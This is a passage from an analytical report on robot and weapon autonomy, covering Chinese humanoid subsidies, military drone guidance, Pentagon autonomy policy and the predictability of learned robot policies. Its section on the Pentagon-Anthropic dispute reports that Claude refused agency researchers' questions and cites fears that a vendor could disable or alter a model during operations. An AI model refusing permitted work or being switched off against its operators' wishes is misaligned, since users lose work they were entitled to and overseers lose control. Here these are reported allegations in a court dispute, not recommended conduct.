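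Price does not explain why factories buy so few humanoids. Unitree sold more than 5,500 of them for 868 million yuan in 2025, or just under 158,000 yuan each. That is below Guotai's threshold of 160,000 yuan, but the threshold applies to a robot that can replace a worker. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, conceded in November 2026 that trained robots often succeed at fixed workstations but are still not efficient enough, and that in precision work "the last few millimeters remain unresolved".

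The company's four-legged robots do better on these tests. Power companies, oil companies and a steelmaker use them to inspect substations, chemical sites and coal mines, which keeps people out of danger. The buyers Gasgoo names are state-owned, so not fully independent, but they needed inspections before anyone offered them robots.

Buyers worldwide acquired about 7,000 humanoid robots for industrial and professional use in 2025, and many of those went to research institutes and data-collection centres. Advance.hr's *Kina usporava planove proizvođača humanoida* (2026), which cites Reuters for the figure, compares it with the 542,000 conventional industrial robots that factories installed in 2024.

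### How Chinese policy turns into orders

The process starts with the Communist Party's guidelines for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which named humanoid robots one of six new drivers of growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. Provincial and city officials learn from the plan which industries Beijing wants them to build up, although it doesn't order any robots, and they respond with plans of their own, such as Shanghai's for 2025 to 2028.

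Public funds then invest in the makers. The central government has set up one national and three regional venture funds to invest 1 trillion yuan in robotics and other new technologies over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year across all these industries, less than half the investment iiMedia counted in embodied AI in six months. These funds are so small a part of the money that their main effect may be to reassure private investors that Beijing will keep supporting the sector.

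Some local governments also lower the price by paying up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or offering discounts on humanoids. Such support rewards a maker for each robot it delivers, whether or not the robot ever works autonomously.

Of the ways of creating demand for robots, data-collection centres are the most likely to mislead an investor. Staff there steer humanoids by remote control to record training data for learned policies. Outlook Business cites a *Financial Times* count of more than 90 centres, many of them paid for jointly by local governments and robot makers. *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, quotes an unnamed person close to investors as saying local governments could put up 80 to 90% of the first investment in joint ventures with robot companies.

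Suppose a city puts 85 million yuan into a centre and a robot maker puts in 15 million. The centre then buys 60 million yuan worth of the maker's robots. The maker has spent 15 million yuan, plus the cost of building the robots, to gain 60 million yuan in sales. If investors value the maker at 50 times its sales, the deal has added 3 billion yuan to its value without an order from any factory. The same unnamed person estimated that some companies would lose 60 to 70% of their value without revenue tied to such centres. That is one person's guess, but the chief executive of Mech-Mind, a robotics company with its own shares to sell, has publicly accused highly valued rivals of relying on data centres and deals with related companies.

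A data-collection centre can advance autonomy even if it fails the test of customer demand. Its robots save no labour because each needs a person to steer it, but the recordings may help train the next model to do the task alone. A subsidised dancing robot contributes much less to autonomy.

State companies also buy robots. The national electricity company, State Grid, ordered 6.8 billion yuan ($1 billion) worth of humanoid, two-armed and other robots, according to The Business Times' *How many will survive?*. The order is four times Unitree's 2025 revenue. State Grid has dangerous work for robots, but it also answers to the government that wrote the five-year plan, and we can't tell from the total how many of the robots are humanoids. A second order, placed after a year of use and paid for from the maintenance budget, would be much better evidence of customer demand.

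Governments also loosen rules, as when Chinese authorities relaxed the limit on driverless cars per remote operator. For humanoids, stock market approval has moved faster than safety rules. The Shanghai exchange approved Unitree's listing application in a record 73 days, having examined it in advance. Wang Bing, who runs a humanoid incubator in Shanghai, told The Business Times that China still needs to establish safety standards and might have to test robots in real homes before selling them to families.

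Tech Buzz China, a newsletter whose author visited the industry, doubted that humanoids would soon help in the home but was impressed by how capital, factories, data, customers and local governments were all helping to develop them. That combined support is an advantage if the robots eventually work, but it also means that orders, investment and official praise can all rise without independent evidence that the robots work.

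### The United States and South Korea

Apart from military contracts, Washington has used trade barriers and exemptions more than purchases. It has restricted imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to a summary by UDLAP Observatorio Global, a Mexican university's research group. In September 2025 the Commerce Department had already opened an investigation into whether imported robots threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. These measures apply to where a robot comes from, not how much it may decide alone, so they protect American makers without slowing autonomy itself. They may also make Unitree more dependent on Chinese public money, because American laboratories are among its independent customers.

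The federal government influences the deployment of driverless cars mainly by granting exemptions from safety standards written for cars with human drivers. A company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals may need one, and the law allows each manufacturer 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit to 100,000 in stages, but the Senate did not pass it. A House draft in January 2026 proposed a limit of 90,000. In 2025 the federal regulator promised to process applications faster, and that August it allowed Zoox to give demonstration rides in cars without steering wheels.

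A higher exemption limit would matter a great deal to Zoox and little to Waymo, which already has thousands of cars with steering wheels on the road. It would remove an obstacle to existing demand, whereas a Chinese data centre creates orders where there might otherwise be none. Robotaxis already do well on two of the four tests, since the riders are independent and many come back, but investors still cover the losses.

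South Korea had strong customer demand for robots long before it had a humanoid policy. Its factories have about one industrial robot for every ten employees, the highest density in the world. Car and electronics makers bought most of these robots to do specific jobs. In April 2025, the industry ministry brought companies and universities together in the K-Humanoid Alliance, with plans for more than 1 trillion won of public and private investment by 2030. The government has also allowed certified delivery robots on pavements since November 2023.

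Hyundai plans to use Atlas humanoid robots at its plant in the American state of Georgia from 2028. In January 2026 its South Korean union said that no such robot would enter its members' workplaces without an agreement. Chinese unions can't slow adoption in this way, because the Communist Party controls the only legal trade union federation.

### When Beijing slowed the money

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots in November 2025, when the country had more than 150 companies making them. Cheng (2026) reported in *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market* that the agency warned again on 28 August 2026 and urged companies and local governments to stop blindly following trends.

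In September the securities regulator went beyond warning and informally told banks and investment firms that it was setting a higher bar for humanoid listings. Companies had to show recurring revenue and either shrinking losses or real innovation, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026). Chinese regulators call this "window guidance", which has no published text but is hard to ignore for companies that need approval. One of Reuters' sources said listings were effectively frozen, while another said there was no formal ban.

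Tan (2026), in *China’s robot boom hits an unexpected speed bump*, observes that the slowdown put local officials in an awkward position. Beijing had encouraged them to build up the industry, and many had invested public money that a listing would have helped them recover. These officials and the regulator answer to the same Party but now have conflicting interests.

Financing did become harder. City News Service reports that shareholders in some private companies were offering their shares at 65 to 80% of the value set in the last funding round, and that one company postponed a listing planned for October. The regulator was not the only cause. Shares in Geekplus, a warehouse robot maker listed in Hong Kong, had fallen 81% since January even though its revenue grew by 25% in the first half of the year, which suggests that falling share prices can be as poor a guide to demand as rising ones.

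The technology has shown little sign of slowing so far. On 30 October the broker Daiwa lowered its forecast for humanoid shipments but still expected 54,000 in 2026 and 112,000 in 2027. China produced 12,800 in 2025, about 90% of the world total. Companies that raised money in the first half of the year can spend it for some time, and Unitree has its 6.1 billion yuan. Two months is too short a time to judge the effect on research.

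Smaller companies may have to cut back later. Dobot, which makes robot arms and has added a humanoid, spent 102 million yuan on research in the first half of 2026, almost a third of its revenue, and lost 108 million yuan. A company with such losses eventually needs new investors. If many such companies close, fewer teams will work on autonomy, but the surviving companies could hire their engineers.

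The new listing conditions could also increase the pressure for autonomy. A maker that can no longer rely on a data centre to qualify for listing has to find factories that will pay every year, and those factories will want robots that work without help. The regulator was protecting shareholders and did not ask how predictable the robots were. A company could meet its conditions by renting out remote-controlled dancing robots. Still, the regulator slowed a favoured industry within weeks without passing a law, which shows how quickly a government can act when companies need its permission to raise money.

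### The case for support in an ageing country

Supporters can accept most of this and still defend the policy, because governments often buy a technology before it is ready. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, for missiles and spacecraft, and civilian customers followed once prices fell. Chinese electric cars also had years of state support before they won customers at home and abroad. By that standard, a lack of commercial buyers in 2026 shows only that humanoids are at an early stage. Supporters can also argue that a single company may be unwilling to pay for training recordings that would help its competitors.

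Ageing populations give governments a reason to support robot development early. China's workforce is shrinking and its labour costs are rising, and South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. If robots take 15 years to become useful carers or factory workers, a government that waits for a severe labour shortage before acting will get them too late.

The argument fits some robots much better than others. Chinese factories installed more industrial robots over five years than the rest of the world combined, and those robots already do work that factories would otherwise have to find people to do. A humanoid that costs 300,000 yuan and is half as efficient as the worker it assists would pay for itself in two years only if that worker cost 300,000 yuan a year, nearly four times Guotai's figure. Home care is further off. Wang Bing thinks humanoids might enter households within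 ten years, and he calls that estimate optimistic.

According to MERICS, China also has youth unemployment of around 17% and nearly 300 million migrant workers, many of whom have insecure jobs and little protection if they lose them. Robots could relieve a shortage of welders or carers and still leave these people worse off, especially since MERICS doesn't expect the government to expand the welfare state to support them.

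An ageing country that halted conventional factory robots would therefore lose output immediately. If it halted humanoids, the early losses would mainly be research, recordings and the returns investors hoped for, but its government would also have to consider that it may need humanoids as workers in the 2030s.

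## Working out why armed forces want autonomy and how they press suppliers for it

An army at war quickly learns whether its robots work, because it uses them within weeks of buying them. But much of the benefit comes from keeping soldiers away from danger, which remote control already does. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. Such bombs had caused over 40% of American casualties in Iraq. Technicians usually steered the robots from behind cover.

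The roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, list four military benefits of autonomy: one soldier can do the work of many, operations can cover larger areas for longer, each soldier can see and strike further, and fewer of one's own side die. Remote control alone provides the longer reach, the reduction in deaths, and much of the added coverage. An army that gave up autonomy but kept remote control would therefore lose the most where remote control fails.

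### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

A drone pilot steers by radio, and a jammer blocks the pilot's signal by transmitting a stronger one. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a target carrying a jammer of equal power, the jamming that reaches the drone is (5,000 / 100)² = 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The drone is therefore most likely to lose contact with its pilot just before it hits the target.

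Both armies in Ukraine use small first-person-view drones, which carry explosives and send live video to a pilot wearing goggles. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of the Ukrainian ones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one cause, along with faults, weather and inexperienced pilots. Even so, they credited small drones with 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

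The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and onboard software guides the drone through the final approach, even after the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such software raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may save drones with the software for easier targets or better pilots.

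The gain also depends on price. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the software company Auterion about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, or roughly $1,500 per kit, compared with the $500 drone assumed in the table.

| Version | Share that hit | Drones per hit | Equipment cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot only | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| With kit, at the claimed rate | 75% | 1.3 | $2,667 |
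| With kit, at a lower rate | 50% | 2 | $4,000 |

At these prices, the kit saves money only if more than 60% of the drones hit their targets. It saves pilots' time in both cases, because a crew flies at most two missions per hit instead of almost seven. A cheaper kit would pay for itself at a much lower success rate.

In this arrangement the software takes over the steering, but a person has still chosen the target. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot can see a target, the drone has to turn back, crash or find one itself. Only a drone that finds its own target is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Ukraine's security service said that when it attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones in June 2025, software took over the drones that lost their signal and flew them along planned routes. Nobody outside the service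 has confirmed how many drones needed the software.

Since 2024, both armies have also avoided jamming without autonomy by flying drones that unwind a hair-thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, and radio jammers cannot affect it. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag, and the range is usually no more than about 20 kilometres. Within that range, armies have less need for autonomy to overcome jamming, so a halt on autonomous target selection would weaken them less.

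### Attacks that leave no time for approval

Warships have carried guns that fire by themselves since 1980, when the US Navy began installing the Phalanx. The system finds an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and opens fire, while a sailor can only switch it on or off. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that appears over the horizon 14 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. The gun can hit it only within about the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in roughly two seconds.

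Even slow attackers can overwhelm the person approving each shot if enough of them arrive at once. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force. A propeller-driven attack drone takes hours to cross the country, so an operator has time to decide about any one of them. But if 30 reach the same city within a minute and she needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only six in that time. More operators would help, as would letting one person approve a whole group.

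Automatic defence systems have killed people on their own side. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Lin and colleagues also describe a South African robotic cannon that malfunctioned in 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14.

The argument that weapons need autonomy to react quickly is strongest for defensive weapons like the Phalanx, which operates in a small patch of sky where almost nothing civilian moves as fast as a missile. The argument is weaker for attack, since attackers can often choose their moment. It applies mainly to targets that would move or hide while somebody waited for permission, and these may be in places full of civilians. An army could accept a halt on autonomous attack and keep the defences it most needs.

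### Too few operators for too many machines

Arkin and Sukhatme think that armies that need fewer soldiers save money and can avoid conscription. They also suggest that one bomb-disposal technician could run several robots at once if each needed less steering. This is the same fan-out argument as for warehouse robots, except that an army can't always hire another operator, because drone crews take time to train and, in Ukraine, both sides target them.

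Replacing a drone's pilot with software may eliminate fewer jobs than it seems to. In 2011 a US Air Force general said that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. Many of them maintained the aircraft or studied its video, and software that only flies the plane would not replace them.

Cheap drones also need fewer pilots than their numbers suggest. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, or about 12,300 a day. Because a pilot can fly one after another, 1,230 pilots making ten flights each could use up a day's supply. But an army that wanted 1,000 drones in the air together would need 1,000 pilots, whose radio signals would interfere with each other.

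The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. The operation took three people instead of nine, but results from three drones are poor evidence of how a swarm of a thousand would work.

### Congress's goal and the desert races

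The pressure on American suppliers began long before the war in Ukraine. In its defence act for 2001, Congress set targets for one-third of strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues call these targets mandates and warned that the deadlines could lead to a "rush to market" with poorly designed machines. But Congress described the targets as a goal and referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so it was asking for vehicles without crews, which did not have to make their own decisions.

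The armed forces met neither target. In 2010 every American bomber still had a crew. By 2012 almost a third of all US military aircraft were unmanned, but most of those were Ravens, small hand-launched scout planes. In 2009 the army cancelled Future Combat Systems, the programme meant to supply much of its robotic ground fleet. Arkin and Sukhatme wrote in 2015 that small scouting robots had done well in Afghanistan and Iraq but had not become standard equipment, partly because the forces still bought them using methods designed for tanks and planes.

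The ground-vehicle goal had more effect outside the army. To help reach it, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million in 2004 to the team whose driverless vehicle could complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. The following year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town with other traffic, where six vehicles finished and Carnegie Mellon University's team won.

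Google hired several of the leading engineers from the contests when it started its driverless car project, now Waymo, in 2009. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, ran the project. Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon joined him and later co-founded the self-driving truck company Aurora. Dave Ferguson, also from the Carnegie Mellon team, co-founded Nuro. The contests had brought these engineers together and shown investors that driverless cars could be made to work.

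So a goal that the army missed helped start a civilian industry. A halt covering only weapons would have left DARPA's races untouched, and the army could still have funded the same research under a halt covering only civilian cars. Civilian technology now also reaches the military, since much of the hardware in a first-person-view drone comes from the hobby market.

### Replicator and the budgets that followed

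In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years for about $1 billion. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. According to news reports, the forces had received only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some were unreliable, some were too expensive or slow to build in quantity, and the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control drones from different makers together.

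The Pentagon then moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and started a separate programme, Drone Dominance, to buy cheap attack drones. Its first phase called for 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each from up to 12 companies. Later phases were to have fewer companies, larger orders and prices closer to $2,300. To stay in the programme, a company has to cut its costs and do well in trials where soldiers fly its drones. The trials put pressure on suppliers to make drones easier to fly, and onboard guidance is one way to do that.

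Money for autonomy has grown faster than deliveries. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, a little over 1% of the total. Of this, $9.4 billion was for aircraft and only $210 million for ground vehicles. For 2027 it asked for about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. Congress decides how much of these requests to grant. Both figures also include machines that people steer remotely, so they show that the Pentagon wants many more uncrewed machines, but not how many decisions it wants those machines to make.

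China publishes no comparable figure. Its 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, the Chinese military's term for fighting with AI. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. The parade is weak evidence of how well these machines operate on their own, because governments choose what to show. In October 2025, the European Commission proposed a drone defence initiative that was to be fully working by the end of 2027. The German company Helsing has sold Ukraine thousands of attack drones with onboard guidance.

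### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012. Its 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people assume that American rules do. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kind of target it may attack, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes.

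The directive also requires realistic testing and trained operators. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or request instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them.

| Weapon | Who picks the individual target | Senior review |
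|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | The pilot | Not required |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision | The weapon | Not required |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | The weapon | Required twice |
| Drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers and attacks them | The weapon | Required twice |

The directive forbids none of these weapons, including the last. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the policy without asking Congress. The directive is an internal check, so its strictness depends on the people in charge. A supplier that wanted a firmer limit would have to write one into its contract.

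### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic had such a limit in its contract terms, and the Pentagon tried to remove it. The dispute concerns Claude, a language model with no body, but it shows how far a government may go when a supplier refuses one kind of autonomy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts.

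American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

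That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an equivalent clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

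Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He might instead treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous, and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel the company to supply it without the limits.

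Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it wanted a say in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could not reasonably wait for that call. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during active operations and had become hostile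 in the press.

His broader argument does not depend on sabotage. In a television interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he pointed out that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers. If Anthropic's terms keep them from using Claude for weapons, he said, the company is a risk to that supply chain. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to particular military operations, and that it knew better than its customer where its model failed.

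The Pentagon had used two laws for the designation, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic under the first, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the company could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticism. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here."

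On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, this law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that it doesn't require hostile intent. The way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company never touched the model again. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

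The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Judge Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting appeals judge thought that the second law required malicious intent too.

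Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from another supplier. The dispute is about what further measures it may take against Anthropic. Judge Lin's ruling still protects the company from the widest one, the ban on all business with military contractors. The Pentagon has now stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November the court had not decided.

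Anthropic's refusal did little to limit autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. The pressure did not ruin the company either. It listed on the stock market on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and the agreement it lost was worth at most a ten-thousandth of that. A small drone maker with the Pentagon as its main customer could not afford to refuse, so governments will probably find most robot suppliers easier to press than Anthropic.

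### Arkin's case for robots that obey the law

Amodei's objection was that Claude was not reliable enough, which leaves open how reliable a weapon would have to be. Ronald Arkin, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on military autonomy, had argued in 2007 that a robot need not be perfect, only better than human soldiers at obeying the laws of war. He thought this possible because a robot has no fear or anger and does not need to protect itself. It can risk being destroyed by holding its fire until it is sure, when a frightened soldier might shoot first.

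Lin and colleagues supported the argument with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines thought non-combatants should be treated with respect and dignity. About 10% reported having mistreated a non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour. Lin and colleagues suggested that robots could also record what soldiers did, which might deter abuses. But the survey covers conduct of all kinds, and a robot that only decides when to fire would not stop a soldier from beating a prisoner.

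Arkin designed software he called an ethical governor, which checks each shot a robot proposes against coded rules and blocks any that break them. In one simulation, based on a real incident in 2006, a drone found a group of Taliban fighters in a cemetery, and the governor stopped it from firing because the rules of engagement protected the site. The simulation supplied the facts the governor needed to apply the rules, such as who the people were and where they stood.

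Critics reply that establishing those facts is most of the problem. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that a camera can detect a person but cannot reliably tell whether that person is a civilian, which may depend on what they are doing and why. For example, someone carrying a rifle may be a farmer guarding his sheep. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow added that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody it would be fair to punish.

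Arkin's comparison also leaves out the remote operator. He compares the robot with a soldier in danger, but an army that can build an autonomous robot can usually build a remotely operated one, whose operator is also out of danger and able to hold fire. Autonomy is justified on legal grounds only if the robot does better than that operator. It may do so where the operator is exhausted or can see very little, but nobody has shown that it does so in a town full of civilians.

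Sharkey campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, while Arkin preferred a moratorium on their use until they could obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Applying Arkin's standard would require measuring how often soldiers break those laws, a figure armies have little reason to publish, and predicting how often a robot would break them in places where nobody has yet tested it.

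## Judging how far a robot's behaviour can be predicted as its autonomy widens

Suppose a warehouse has two robot arms that pack boxes. The first drops one box in 100, always one with a shiny surface. The second drops one box in 1,000, and nobody can find a pattern. The second arm is more reliable, meaning that it succeeds more often at a defined task under defined conditions. But the first arm is more predictable, because the staff can say in advance which boxes it will drop. They can prevent almost all of its drops by packing shiny boxes by hand, but they can only clear up after the second arm.

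*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes knowing the process by which a machine does its task from knowing the outcome. Nearly everyone can predict that they will lose to a good chess program, though few can predict its next move. A robot can also be unpredictable without making a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. A warehouse cart that chooses its own next shelf may always choose sensibly and still turn up in an aisle where a cleaner did not expect it.

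The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study of predictability for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons. According to a later digest of UNIDIR's research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand's *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), the study found that predictability depends on the machine, its surroundings and how well the people involved understand it. An engineer who has watched the cart for a year can foresee more than a temporary worker on her first night shift. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* adds that, since all autonomous systems fail at some point, people can know that harm will happen without knowing when or how.

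The digest goes further and calls autonomous weapons "inherently unpredictable". The claim is easier to accept for weapons than for robots in general, because weapons face enemies who try to fool them, and robots such as warehouse carts usually do not.

### Why long tasks fail more often than short ones

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error.

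| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes errors ten times rarer, so it will usually complete a 100-step task instead of usually failing.

A more autonomous robot takes more steps between human checks. If a person tells a robotic cart what to fetch each time, she soon notices when it brings the wrong shelf. But if the cart plans a whole afternoon of fetching, one misread label at noon can spoil every order until somebody checks.

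The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but many errors are harmless if the robot can detect and correct them, as when an arm drops a towel and picks it up again. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps and corrects nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that succeeds at 99.9% and corrects none. Either would complete 90% of its 100-step tasks.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University analysed this problem in 2010 for systems that learn by copying recordings of skilled people. One mistake may take a robot into a situation that the recordings don't include, where it has learned nothing useful and keeps making mistakes. If the robot has a 1% chance of error at each step and can't recover, it gets an average of 37 steps wrong in a 100-step task, compared with one if each error stayed isolated. In 2011, Ross,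 Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in which engineers let the robot run, ask people what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on their answers. The method works, but the robot has to make the mistakes before anyone can correct them.

Multiplying the success rates of a task's parts can overestimate how often a robot will complete the whole task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on when told to do either, but consistently failed when told to do both in that order. If each half had worked 95% of the time, multiplication would have predicted about 90% success for the pair. This is a single example, but it is a good reason not to approve a robot for a long task solely because it has passed tests on the parts.

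### What happens when conditions change

Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm that developers have used since 2023 to compare learned policies. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", into movements. Developers usually test a policy on four groups of ten tasks, running each task 50 times. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 runs, or 98.35%.

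These scores are less impressive than they look, because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took ten policies with scores of 76% to 98% and tested them while changing seven things one at a time, including the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the lighting. Other developers have since tested newer policies on the same altered tasks. The last three rows below come from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

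| Policy | Unaltered tasks | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| MCF-Proto, May 2026 | – | 69.7% | 66.0% | 80.1% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| ABot-M0, October 2026 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
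| ΔWAM, October 2026 | – | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

π0 succeeds 94% of the time, but only 16% of the time after someone moves the camera, a drop that a factory manager who knew only the first figure would be unlikely to predict. In most rows of the table, a new camera position or starting pose lowers success the most because it changes the geometry, which new wallpaper does not. The arm needs quite different commands to reach the same cup from a different pose, and the policy has learned which commands go with which pictures.

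Rewording the instruction did less harm than Fei and colleagues had expected, so to find out why, they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. On one group of tasks, it did about as well as before. When they changed the target from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined, the arm still tended to go for the original object. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". When they removed the target bottle, the gripper closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood.

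An arm that always repeats the recorded movement is easy to predict for anyone who has seen these experiments. But a developer who believed the arm was following instructions would have predicted the wrong movement, and before the tests she had no reason to doubt that belief, because the scores were high.

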